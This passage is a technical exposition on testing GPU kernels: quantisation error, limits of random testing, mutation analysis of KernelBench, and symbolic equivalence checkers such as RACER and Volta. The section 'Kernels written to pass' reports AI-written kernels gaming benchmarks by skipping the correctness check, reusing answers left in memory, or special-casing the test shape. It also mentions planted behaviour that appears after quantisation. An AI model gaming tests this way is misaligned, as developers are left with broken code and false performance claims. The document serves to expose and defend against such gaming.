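Quantisation errors are usually much larger than the errors of a correct kernel. One fp32 rounding changes a number by at most 0.000006 per cent, while rounding to E2M1 can change it by 20 per cent and turns the smallest numbers in a block into 0. A model can tolerate such errors only because many of them partly cancel and developers choose the scales with care. Developers have to test the whole model to find out whether it tolerates them.

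NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that converting DeepSeek-R1-0528, a large reasoning model released in 2025, from FP8 to NVFP4 reduced its accuracy on benchmarks by 1 per cent or less. NVFP4 takes about 1.8 times less memory than FP8. The FP8 baseline is the original model, since DeepSeek trained it and released its weights in that format. The accuracy figure comes from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware that runs NVFP4.

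A small loss in a benchmark score can hide many changed answers. On a 1,000-question benchmark, a quantised model might get 50 questions wrong that the original got right, and 40 right that the original got wrong. Its score would fall by one percentage point, although at least 90 answers had changed. A developer who needs the quantised model to behave like the original should count changed answers as well as compare scores.

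Badly chosen scales can do much more damage. The scale of the bias, the constant that a layer adds to each sum, is the input scale times the weight scale. If both are 10⁻⁵, a bias of 0.3 becomes the integer 3 billion, which is beyond the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. ONNX Runtime's *Fix INT32 bias overflow in QOperator INT8 symmetric quantization* reports that some models lost more than 51 per cent of their accuracy because of this fault. The error was in the tool that prepared the quantised model, so a bit-exact kernel would have reproduced it and still passed a kernel test.

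Kernel faults can also distort measurements of quantisation. If a developer measures a quantised model's accuracy on a new x86 server and a customer runs it on an older one where the arithmetic saturates, the published figure does not apply to the customer's machine. Developers should therefore check that the kernels on each type of machine match the quantised specification before measuring the model.

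Benchmark accuracy is also a poor measure of safety behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. A quantised model can keep its mathematics score and still answer a request that the original refused. Someone may also have planted behaviour that appears only after quantisation. Developers therefore need to repeat the bf16 model's safety tests on the quantised version.

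## Faults that sampled inputs miss

Even with a well-derived tolerance, a test checks a kernel only on the inputs that the tester runs. Testers usually draw these at random, and a series of passes gives only limited statistical evidence about the rest.

### What a run of passes establishes

Suppose a kernel fails on a fraction p of the inputs that a random generator can produce. It passes n independent tests with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 95 per cent upper limit on p, statisticians take the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

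p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. The limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent after 100 passes and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. The approximation is poor for small n, and the exact formula gives a limit of 45 per cent for five tests. A kernel that is wrong on nearly half the generator's inputs has a one in twenty chance of passing all five.

The limit applies only to inputs from that generator, so ten thousand passes on positive inputs show nothing about negative ones. It also holds only if nobody picked the kernel because it passed. If an AI system writes 100 kernels that each fail on 45 per cent of inputs, about five of them will pass all five tests, and the developer will keep those kernels.

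*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks, which range from single operations to whole networks. Each task gives a language model a PyTorch program and the exact shapes of its inputs, and the model has to write a faster replacement. The benchmark then compares the two programs on five random inputs of those shapes. Ouyang and colleagues chose five after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. Of these, 27 did not compile or crashed, and 4 returned a result of the wrong shape. Another 19 returned wrong values on every input, both in a test with 5 inputs and in one with 100, and the remaining 50 passed every time. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others.

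The experiment is good evidence that testing more random inputs adds little, but weaker evidence that the 50 kernels were correct. A single input holds thousands or millions of numbers, so a fault that random numbers can trigger shows up in almost every run, and repeating the draw won't reveal the faults they can't trigger.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 838 published AI-written kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. Five random draws flagged 177 of them, and up to 32 draws flagged 179. Tests that also varied the kind of input found fp32 discrepancies in 136 of the 548 kernels that had passed five draws. Some of these discrepancies are not defects in GPU code. For example, one replacement for ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into 0, also overwrites its input, whereas PyTorch's version does not. This difference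 doesn't show when every input is positive. Another 362 kernels had problems only in fp16 or bf16. Nearly all of those did not accept the format, which their developers had mostly never promised to support.

### 82 bugs in published libraries

Vu and Tan studied faults that the tests of real libraries miss. Their program, RACER, compares kernels as exact formulas instead of comparing their outputs. They used it to find 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. Developers have fixed 29 of the new bugs and acknowledged four more, and outside contributors have validated another eight.

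Vu and Tan sorted the bugs by the main reason tests can miss them. For each bug, they also judged whether a tester with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible tensor value, assuming the tester had an independent reference and knew which settings trigger the bug. The last column of the table gives the bugs that NVIDIA's memory checker, compute-sanitizer, detected in recorded runs.

| Why a test can miss the bug | Bugs | Found by trying every value | Found by memory checker |
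|---|---|---|---|
| Only special input values trigger it | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| It depends on a hidden or unvaried input | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| It writes outside the output | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Its error is below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 |

The hardshrink kernel in attorch, a collection of PyTorch operations rewritten in Triton, was wrong only at a special value. Hardshrink should return 0 for any number whose absolute value is at most a threshold, normally 0.5. The attorch kernel kept numbers equal to the threshold, so it returned 0.5 for an input of 0.5. A random fp32 input almost never equals 0.5 exactly, because fp32 has more than eight million values between 0.5 and 1 alone.

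Hidden inputs include whatever an earlier program left in memory. A kernel in the Triton-distributed library sums a tensor by having each block of threads add its subtotal to one output cell, but nothing sets that cell to 0 first. If the cell holds c, the kernel returns the correct sum plus c. Freshly allocated memory often contains zeros during a test, in which case the answer is correct. Vu and Tan also count tensor layouts and parameter settings that the tests never changed as hidden inputs.

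A kernel can also return correct output while overwriting memory outside it. The squared ReLU gradient kernel in flash-linear-attention processes 4,096 elements per block and does not stop at the end of the data. For a 64-element output, it writes the 64 correct values and then 4,032 more into the memory that follows. A test that compares only the output tensor does not detect this fault.

The errors below the tolerance come from wrong formulas. The InstanceNorm kernel in the library FlagGems stores 1/√(variance + ε) and later recovers the variance from it. After inverting and squaring the stored number, the kernel should subtract ε, but it adds ε instead, so the variance comes out 2ε too high. In PyTorch's default settings, ε is 10⁻⁵ and only a tenth of each new variance enters the running average, so one update is 2 × 10⁻⁶ too high, a fifth of the fixed tolerance in PyTorch's comparison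 function. In bf16, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.008 apart, the fault usually leaves the stored result unchanged. When it does, no test can detect the fault on that input, by Shi's single-run limit.

Vu and Tan warn that such errors can build up over millions of training steps. This error looks fairly harmless because a running average with a constant error settles about 2ε too high. A fixed tolerance cannot distinguish it from a fault of the same size that does accumulate.

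In 40 of the 52 bugs in the largest group, "other", a comparison with an independent reference at the right settings would have exposed the fault. The existing tests never ran the faulty path, contained the same mistake or left out the comparison. In attorch's attention kernel, for example, every attention head (one of several parallel copies of the calculation) used the first head's data. Of the other 12 bugs, seven read beyond the end of a buffer and one overwrites padding inside its own buffer. The remaining four are data races, where threads use the same memory in no fixed order, so the result can change from run to run.

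Trying every value would therefore still miss 35 of the 82 bugs, but by these counts the exhaustive tester and the memory checker together would find at least 61. DBLAT3 was already placing marker values next to a matrix in 1989 to catch stray writes. A tester can also fill new memory with arbitrary numbers before each run to expose a kernel that relies on that memory being zero.

The 82 bugs include only faults that RACER can find, so they are not a representative sample of all kernel faults. RACER could not execute about a fifth of the kernels. It also calculates without rounding, so it cannot detect that a kernel adds in a format with too few bits, and the study contains no precision faults.

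### Measuring a test with deliberate faults

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, used mutation analysis to measure KernelBench's check. They took correct CUDA kernels for 188 of its tasks, applied 124 fixed rules to make 10,303 mutants, and removed those that did not compile, crashed, or were the same program as the original.

Some of the remaining mutants may have no fault that comparing outputs can reveal. Du and colleagues therefore counted only the 7,384 mutants for which they had a witness, meaning an input on which the mutant fails and the correct kernel passes. KernelBench's five standard inputs caught 6,136 of these and missed 1,248, or 16.9 per cent. The table breaks down 7,362 of the 7,384 by type.

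| Type of fault | Example | Mutants | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus sign becomes a minus sign | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes change places | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties for the largest value go to a different element | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | No check for the end of the data | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
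| Precision | A sum accumulates in fp16 | 271 | 78.6% |

Random inputs exercise the arithmetic everywhere, so they usually expose a wrong sign. They miss boundary faults because the benchmark's shapes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements never runs. Synchronisation faults appear only with unlucky timing, which is rare in small, regular workloads. Most precision faults stay within the tolerance, for which Du and colleagues use KernelBench's value of 10⁻², both absolute (atol) and relative (rtol).

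The overall figure depends on the mix of mutants, and nobody knows the mix of real faults. Nearly half of these mutants are arithmetic, which tests catch best. If each type had equal weight, the check would miss about 28 per cent. The precision figure mostly reflects one rule, which stores a result via fp16 and produced 169 of the about 213 precision mutants that went undetected. The rounding error of fp16 is about 0.05 per cent, so a tolerance of 1 per cent catches it only in special cases, such as numbers too large for the format. Whether storing a result via fp16 is a fault depends on the precision plan, which KernelBench does not specify.

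In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, five draws missed 77 of 616 mutants, or 12.5 per cent. The experiment left another 450 undecided, so that figure is uncertain too.

A fault inside a whole network may not show in its final output. Du and colleagues also put mutants into 48 complete architectures. Among those with a witness, 17.3 per cent escaped the standard inputs, about the same as for single operations, though the search for witnesses was much shallower. Of all distinct mutants, 43 per cent escaped, compared with 26 per cent for single operations. In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, 90 per cent of the mutants survived, against 11 per cent in ResNet-18, whose layers repeatedly normalise their data.

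For two architectures, no fp32 kernel can be judged, because PyTorch's own fp32 result differs from its fp64 result by more than the benchmark's tolerance, in one case at 9,379 positions.

### A softmax that returns only zeros

One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. For a row x₁ to xₙ, the outputs are

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The standard inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each exponential lies between 1 and 2.718. The numerator is therefore at most 2.718 and the denominator at least 393,216, so no output can exceed about 6.9 × 10⁻⁶. The average output is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

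A kernel that ignores its input and returns zeros is therefore wrong by at most 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ at any position, so it passes a tolerance of 10⁻² by a factor of more than 1,000. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) give this proof in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* and found that zeros still passed easily in a later version of the benchmark with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Extra random draws cannot help, because the kernel passes on every input the generator can produce. The failure rate that the rule of 3/n bounds is zero.

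Less absurd mistakes pass for the same reason. Martínez and Sorensen found that the check accepted a softmax kernel that skipped half its output positions, another that stored every value one place too far to the right, and a third that lacked a necessary barrier between threads.

The cause is the fixed part of the tolerance, atol, which does not shrink with the output. In a row of 64 numbers the average output is 0.016, so even an atol of 10⁻² is strict enough to reject a kernel that returns all zeros. DBLAT3 has no fixed term, since it divides every error by a gauge computed from the inputs. A tester could also check that each row of a softmax adds up to 1, or compare the logarithms of the outputs. For this task the logarithm of a typical output is about −13, so an atol of 10⁻² is small by comparison. Du and colleagues found 28 mutants of softmax that survived because of the tolerance,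 but only 9 of log-softmax.

### Why harsher inputs have a limit

Du and colleagues found that testing with larger and more varied numbers, an obvious remedy, soon makes the test reject correct kernels. In a sum of 4,096 products with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by more than 300 pushed the difference between two correct kernels past the tolerance. The terms cancelled, so the result and the tolerance stayed small while the rounding error grew. Much larger inputs caused no false rejections when they all had the same sign.

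Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), which illustrates the appeal of harsher inputs, tested 24 kernels, nine with seeded bugs, using varied random inputs and a high-precision CPU reference. Du and colleagues had no code for this kind of test, so they rebuilt it from its description and used inputs spread over six orders of magnitude. Their version caught 86.2 per cent of mutants but rejected correct kernels 107 times. Li and colleagues, the team behind *KernelMutate*, similarly found that their full test suite flagged seven of 16 kernels labelled as correct. Five ordinary random draws flagged none of the 16 and still caught all ten seeded bugs in that collection.

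Correct kernels can fail the comparison even on standard inputs. Martínez and Sorensen wrote a plain loop for a matrix–vector product that adds about a million products for each output, and its results differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct outputs are near 262,000, so the difference is about 0.02 per cent, twice the tolerance. Kahan summation, which keeps track of the part that each addition rounds away, reduced the difference to about 0.03.

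Five matrix kernels written in Triton failed because Triton multiplies fp32 matrices in TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA GPUs. TF32 cuts each input from 23 fraction bits to 10 so that the fast tensor cores can process it. The kernels passed once Martínez and Sorensen switched them to full fp32. The original versions had used a different precision from the reference, and KernelBench did not indicate which precision to use.

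A tolerance calculated for each input, like numoracle's, grows with the terms, so the tester can use harsher inputs. With a fixed tolerance, the tester has to check that a correct kernel passes on each input before using that input.

### Two well-chosen inputs

Du and colleagues looked for the smallest useful set of inputs for each task by repeatedly picking the input that caught the most mutants not yet caught. Two inputs per task caught 98.0 per cent of all witnessed mutants, compared with 83.1 per cent for the five standard ones. The best pair was usually one ordinary random input plus one aimed at a particular weakness. Ordinary inputs are still necessary because they alone caught 90 of the mutants. An input that is mostly zeros can miss a kernel that reads the wrong element, because that element is usually zero too.

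Choosing inputs and scoring them on the same mutants inflates the score, so Du and colleagues also chose the inputs with half of each task's mutants and scored them on the other half, where two inputs caught 94.8 per cent. Both halves came from the same rules applied to the same kernels, so the score for real faults could be lower. They say that the method can compare test suites but cannot certify a kernel that passes.

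A language model wrote the targeted inputs, and the information it was given made a large difference. Random fuzzing caught 21.6 per cent of 1,154 mutants that had escaped the standard inputs. The model caught 42.9 per cent when told only that tests may miss subtle bugs. It caught 61.0 per cent when given a description of the fault types and the safe range of inputs, although it also had more attempts. It caught 57.3 per cent when shown ten mutants instead, perhaps because its inputs focused on those ten.

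### Kernels written to pass

The calculations so far assume that faults arise by accident. A kernel's author, human or machine, can also tailor the kernel to the test, as with the Strassen kernels that clear small entries to earn a better accuracy grade. AI systems do this often enough to distort results. Developers also use benchmark scores as rewards when they train models to write kernels, and this training favours any kernel that passes the test, correct or not.

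In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with evolutionary search. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, but outsiders failed to reproduce the gains. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a weakness in the evaluation code that sometimes let it skip the correctness check. No choice of test inputs could have exposed this, because in those cases the comparison did not take place.

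*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes several kinds of gaming that KernelBench's developers have seen. Some kernels do no work but pass the check because the reference program has just left the right answer in the memory that the check reads. Others call an existing library instead of doing the task, or finish their work outside the timed period.

Other faulty kernels exploit the distribution of test inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a ReLU kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the benchmark's shape. This is correct for positive numbers, which were all the benchmark used, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speed-up. It computed ReLU correctly for other shapes, so a test that varied only the shape would have passed it.

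Sometimes nobody can tell whether a fault is deliberate or accidental. In January 2026 the company Wafer described a kernel that its AI agent had written for AMD's GPUs, with a claimed speed-up of 104 times. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) reports that the kernel was reading garbage data and passed every check until the team added one for determinism, which requires the same input to give the same output each time.

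### Repairs

Sakana's researchers responded with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark with more varied test conditions, and uses language models to check kernels for correctness. They report that their system still beats PyTorch on practical tasks under the new rules.

The Stanford lab added a plausibility test that checks a kernel's running time and ignores its outputs. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 takes about 137 billion operations. NVIDIA's H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel that finishes sooner has skipped some of the work. The same reasoning applies to the fake ReLU. Its task reads and writes 12.9 gigabytes in total, which takes an H100 at least 3.8 milliseconds. PyTorch takes about 7 milliseconds,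 so a 374-fold speed-up would mean finishing in less than 0.02 milliseconds. The test catches only impossible speeds, so it can miss a kernel that skips a tenth of its work.

Repairs can also introduce new gaps. The lab enlarged many tasks because the old ones finished too quickly to time properly. Longer rows make softmax outputs smaller, so this change may well have contributed to the all-zero problem. The lab also offers inputs from several distributions, but the tasks do not use them by default.

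Zhang and colleagues changed both the correctness test and the speed comparison. Their hidden tests use the standard inputs and copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also tightened the fp32 tolerance to 10⁻³ and let PyTorch use TF32, which makes its matrix products much faster. They tested seven language models in May 2026 and kept the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts at each task. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed before the changes and 0.88 times after them.

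Most of this drop comes from the faster PyTorch rather than from exposing wrong kernels. On tasks that combine several operations, TF32 alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17. In 14 per cent of the 250 tasks, at least one model wrote a kernel that was correct on the standard inputs but failed a hidden test. Not all of these failures came from attempts to cheat. One normalisation kernel computed a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a known numerical mistake, and was wrong by up to 0.24 when the inputs were three times as large.

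Some kernels passed even the stricter tests by exploiting them. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the source code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed that four exploited the test. The team then removed the test inputs and settings from the instructions and had the models write those kernels again, after which none of the four exploits worked.

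Du and colleagues scored this protocol on their mutants, and it detected 8.5 percentage points more of them than the original check. The tighter tolerance contributed 4.5 points of that gain and the hidden inputs 4.0. All four sets of inputs have the same shape, so the code for leftover elements still never runs. Zhang and colleagues kept the shape fixed on purpose, because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. Testing at one shape is reasonable for such a kernel, but it certifies the kernel only for that shape. A library that accepts any shape needs tests at many.

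Zhang and colleagues concede that a model could learn to anticipate four fixed transformations, and that reporting failures back to a model would help it game the hidden tests. They suggest having a language model read each kernel and write inputs that target its likely weaknesses. According to Martínez and Sorensen, one team now checks 1,000 random inputs per kernel, which lowers the statistical limit to 0.3 per cent, but the inputs still come from only one distribution. Another team runs the new kernel before the reference, so that no correct answer is already in memory.

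Martínez and Sorensen consider all such repairs inadequate against a determined adversary. A kernel could compute softmax correctly except when its input contains particular hidden values, which a random test would almost never include. For accidental faults, the evidence from mutants suggests that a few carefully chosen inputs catch most of the faults that comparing outputs can detect. For a kernel whose author may have planted a fault, Martínez and Sorensen want a machine-checked proof that covers every input.

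## Proving two kernels equal in exact arithmetic

A proof that covers every input has to work with formulas instead of sampled numbers. The checker gives each input cell a symbol, such as x₀ or x₁, and runs the kernel on these symbols. Each instruction extends a formula, and every output cell ends up holding one formula. The checker does the same with the reference. If the two formulas for each output cell are equal as functions over the real numbers, the kernels agree on all inputs.

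Vu and Tan call this symbolic equivalence checking. Their program RACER, which found 82 bugs in published libraries, applies it to GPU kernels. The check needs no tolerance because the formulas contain no rounding. In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are the same function, while a kernel that adds ε where it should subtract it computes a different one, however small ε is.

### One wrong pairing, step by step

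Many language models use rotary embeddings to encode the position of each token, which is a word or part of a word. The kernel takes the entries of a vector in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the angle has cosine c and sine s, the pair (a, b) becomes (a·c − b·s, a·s + b·c).

Model families differ in how they form the pairs. In a vector of four entries, GPT-J pairs entry 0 with 1 and entry 2 with 3, while GPT-NeoX pairs 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. vLLM shipped a kernel for GPT-J models that used the NeoX pairing (bug #941).

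To check this kernel, a tester first writes a short Python class that declares the shared inputs, the two programs and their launch configurations (the number of threads and how they are grouped). Vu and Tan use two tokens with four entries each, and one thread per token.

RACER then compiles both kernels to PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents. CUDA and Triton kernels both compile to PTX, so RACER can compare programs written in different languages. The pairing appears only in the PTX addresses, where the reference loads two numbers 4 bytes apart and the vLLM kernel loads two numbers 8 bytes apart.

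Next, RACER executes the instructions on symbols. For the first output cell the vLLM kernel loads c₀ and x₀ and multiplies them, loads s₀ and x₂ and multiplies those, and subtracts. The reference does the same with x₁ in place of x₂:

vLLM kernel: c₀·x₀ − s₀·x₂

Reference: c₀·x₀ − s₀·x₁

Difference: s₀·(x₁ − x₂)

RACER passes the difference to SymPy, a computer algebra system, which tries to simplify it to 0. If it succeeds for every output cell, the kernels are equivalent. Here some symbols remain, but that alone does not prove a fault, because SymPy may fail to simplify a complicated expression that always equals 0. RACER therefore substitutes exact fractions for the symbols. With s₀ = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the difference is 1, so the kernels compute different functions, and RACER reports these values as evidence. For exponentials and square roots, which fractions cannot represent, it calculates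 an interval that is certain to contain the difference and checks whether the interval excludes 0.

The formula also shows which tests would miss the fault. The two kernels agree on this cell whenever s₀ = 0 or x₁ = x₂. Position 0 normally has an angle of 0, whose sine is 0, so both kernels would give the same value in a test with a single token at that position.

Both steps can miss a difference. The faulty hardshrink kernel described earlier is wrong only where an input equals the threshold, a case that trial substitution is unlikely to hit. RACER then uses Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. If Z3 finds a candidate, RACER confirms it by exact substitution. If Z3 shows that no such values exist, the cell is proved equal, provided that RACER translated the formula faithfully. When all three methods fail, RACER reports "Unknown".

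Race or memory errors during execution exposed 35 of the 82 bugs. Of the other 47, substitution exposed 36, Z3 four and simplification alone one. Vu and Tan found the last six by reading the code of kernels with an "Unknown" verdict.

### From one thread to a whole kernel

A real kernel runs thousands of threads that exchange data, and the formulas are meaningful only if the result does not depend on which thread runs first. RACER runs each thread up to a barrier, a point where threads wait for each other, and records every read and write. If one thread writes a cell that another uses, with no barrier between the two accesses, RACER reports a race. Uninitialised memory gets its own symbols, so a kernel that relies on finding zeros there fails the comparison.

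Proving each output cell separately is slow. For a softmax on 4 rows of 64 numbers, a naive version of the method exceeded a 600-second limit. RACER saves time by reusing proofs. Two cells of a matrix product have the same formula except that they refer to different rows and columns, so a proof for one applies to the other after renaming the symbols. In one attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 output cells.

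Vu and Tan ran RACER on 2,408 kernels, most of them in several configurations:

| Outcome | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equal in at least one configuration, no sign of a bug in any | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug in at least one configuration | 197 | 8.2% |
| Time ran out before any decision | 14 | 0.6% |
| RACER refused to execute the kernel | 499 | 20.7% |

The first row does not fully certify 1,698 kernels, because each proof holds only for the configuration that RACER checked and its value depends on the reference. Some references were independent implementations and some were simple versions drafted by an AI agent, but others were the same kernel in another configuration. Proving a kernel equal to itself with a different block size does not reveal a mistake that both versions contain. The second row combines 77 kernels that have a proven difference, 110 that have race or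 memory errors and 23 that have an "Unknown" verdict (some belong to more than one group), and a person has to sort them.

RACER rejects any kernel it cannot model faithfully, such as one in which the input data decide which branch a thread takes. Martínez and Sorensen worry about deliberate faults, such as a kernel that gives a wrong answer when its input contains certain hidden values. If the kernel branches on those values, RACER rejects it. If it selects the wrong answer without branching, the condition becomes part of the formula. Either way, the kernel should not receive a proof.

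### Other equivalence checkers

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, which also compares formulas extracted from PTX. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes DIRIGO, which checks output cells one at a time. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the annotations that a program verifier needs. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) works one level higher, on the rules a compiler uses to replace one group of operators with another.

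| Tool | What it compares | Sizes covered by one proof | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | Two kernels | One configuration | 1,698 of 2,408 kernels |
| Volta | One thread block of each of two kernels | One configuration | All 26 race-free benchmark kernels |
| DIRIGO | A program with custom kernels and its PyTorch original | One input shape | 1,646 of 6,988 programs, in every output cell |
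| ProofWright | A kernel and its PyTorch original | Any length that its contract allows | 14 of 100 kernels |
| TensorRight | Two graphs of operators | Any number and size of dimensions | 115 of 175 rules |

Volta has the strongest theory. Driscoll and colleagues prove that it is sound (kernels it reports as equal agree on all real inputs) and complete (kernels it reports as unequal differ on at least one input). Their proof uses a lemma that every order of running the threads leads to the same formulas, unless there is a race or a deadlock. They verified this lemma in the proof checker Agda. The theorems cover a simplified model of PTX, not Volta's own code.

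Completeness also requires a method that always decides whether two formulas are equal. Two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients match. Driscoll and colleagues extend this to sums of terms that are each a polynomial times the exponential of a polynomial. If the exponents differ, one term eventually outgrows the others, so the terms cannot cancel everywhere.

This covers softmax, where fast kernels use a different formula from the textbook one. To avoid huge exponentials, they first subtract the maximum M of the inputs. For two inputs, the first output is

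exp(x₀ − M) / (exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M)) = exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

because the factor exp(−M) cancels. Volta proved three versions of FlashAttention, a widely used fast attention method, equal to a plain attention kernel in about two and a half minutes each. Z3 gave up on the same formulas.

Volta cannot check RMSNorm because it does not support square roots. It does not support trigonometric functions either. It also requires both kernels to divide the work among thread blocks in the same way, and it compares only the first block of each. It detected nine of the 82 bugs on RACER's list, and unsupported instructions stopped it in 41 cases. The comparison favours RACER, because the list contains only bugs that RACER can find.

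DIRIGO relies on the observation that a faulty kernel is usually wrong in most of its output cells, although only for rare inputs. It picks one cell, works backwards to the inputs that affect it, and uses Z3 to check whether any values of those inputs make the two programs differ. In one KernelBench task, the program takes a minimum over 16 channels, adds up 64 rows and applies the activation function GELU. An AI-written kernel added only half the partial sums. With the benchmark's inputs, the correct and faulty totals are both so negative that GELU returns almost 0. Over 400,000 sampled output cells, the largest error was 0.0005, a twentieth of the tolerance. With symbolic inputs, checking any single output cell is enough to expose the fault.

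Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed KernelBench's test and found bugs in 600. Of these, 374 broke the GPU's rules, for example through races, and 226 computed the wrong formula. In all but 13 of the 226, every sampled cell was wrong, so checking a few cells is an efficient way to find bugs. It does not prove the remaining programs correct, and the researchers estimate that checking every cell would take up to seven years for the largest programs. DIRIGO also treats the exact GELU and a common approximation as equal by default, so a certificate based on it would have to list such exceptions.

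ProofWright can cover every array length because its contracts use a variable for the length. An annotation states, for example, which output cell each thread may write, and the VerCors verifier checks it against the code. VerCors proved that 74 of the 100 kernels have no races or illegal memory accesses. Proving that a kernel computes the right function worked only for the 14 kernels in which each thread computes one output element independently, which excludes sums and matrix products.

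The weak point in ProofWright is the translation of the specification into a contract. ProofWright proves in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, that two formulas for an operation are equal. A language model then rewrites the formula as a contract for the verifier VerCors. Chatterjee and colleagues checked those contracts by hand. In the paper's ReLU example, the Rocq proof uses the correct formula, (x + |x|)/2, but the contract and the kernel both use x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. This may be a misprint, but it shows that a verifier can confirm that a kernel meets its contract when both are wrong.

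### When random tests amount to a proof

Random testing can also give a guarantee if the tester randomises the check itself. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose a kernel returns Ĉ as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The tester picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A·(B·r) with Ĉ·r. This takes three matrix–vector products, about 3n² multiplications instead of n³.

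If Ĉ is wrong, the matrix D = A·B − Ĉ has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. Entry i of D·r is D(i, j)·rⱼ plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of rⱼ makes the total 0. A wrong product therefore passes one check with probability at most one half, and k independent checks with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For n = 4,096, twenty checks reduce this bound to about one in a million and need about 68 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

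The guarantee requires no assumption about the kernel or the matrices, because the randomness is in r. It holds for whatever A and B the user supplied, whereas the 3/n rule for sampled inputs covers only inputs from the source that was sampled. The guarantee holds even for a kernel designed to cheat, provided that the tester picks r after the kernel has returned Ĉ. Each check certifies only one product. Gasieniec (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, credits Freivalds with pioneering certifying algorithms, whose results take much less computation to check than to recompute.

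Rounding weakens the check, because A·(B·r) and Ĉ·r differ even for a correct kernel. In fp32 with n = 4,096, the classical bound allows each entry an error of about 0.024 per cent of its gauge (the sum of the absolute values of its terms). Each sum includes about half of a row's entries, so its total allowance is about half the gauge of one typical entry, and the check can miss a single badly wrong entry. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) replaces the zeros and ones with normally distributed random numbers and shows that, with rounding, the check is more likely to detect larger errors. Whole-number matrices avoid this problem, because a correct kernel returns the exact product and the tester can run the check in fp64.

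A second result covers every input of a given shape, but only for kernels known to compute polynomials. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies to any polynomial of degree d that is not identically 0. If a tester draws each variable independently and uniformly from a set of S numbers, the polynomial is 0 at that point with probability at most d/S. Suppose a kernel should compute (x + y)² but computes x² + y². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2 and is 0 only if x or y is 0. With whole numbers from 0 to 99, the test misses the error in 1.99 per cent of draws, just under the lemma's limit of 2 per cent.

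Each output entry of a matrix product is a polynomial of degree 2 in the entries of A and B. Suppose a faulty GEMM also computes polynomials of degree at most 2, for example because it uses a wrong index. If the inputs are random whole numbers from −8 to 8, it matches the reference exactly with probability at most 2/17. The chance that it matches on seven independent inputs is at most about one in three million. If the assumption about degree holds, passing this test, which BLAS developers can run on a vendor's library, is close to a proof that the library equals the reference for the matrix shape tested.

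The assumption that the kernel computes a low-degree polynomial is about its structure, and no set of outputs can establish it. A kernel that returns a wrong result only when an input equals a certain number violates the assumption. So does NVIDIA's DGEMM, because it checks the range of the inputs before choosing between emulated and native arithmetic, and small whole numbers may never trigger one of the two. The tester therefore has to read the code or control how it was written.

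*Mirage* (2024) describes a program that searches for faster versions of a tensor program. It builds each candidate from a fixed list of operators and tests whether the candidate is equivalent to the original. The test's guarantee covers candidates that contain only division, exponentials and operators that are linear in each input, with at most one exponential on any path from input to output. It excludes operators such as square roots and the SiLU activation, although the search can use both.

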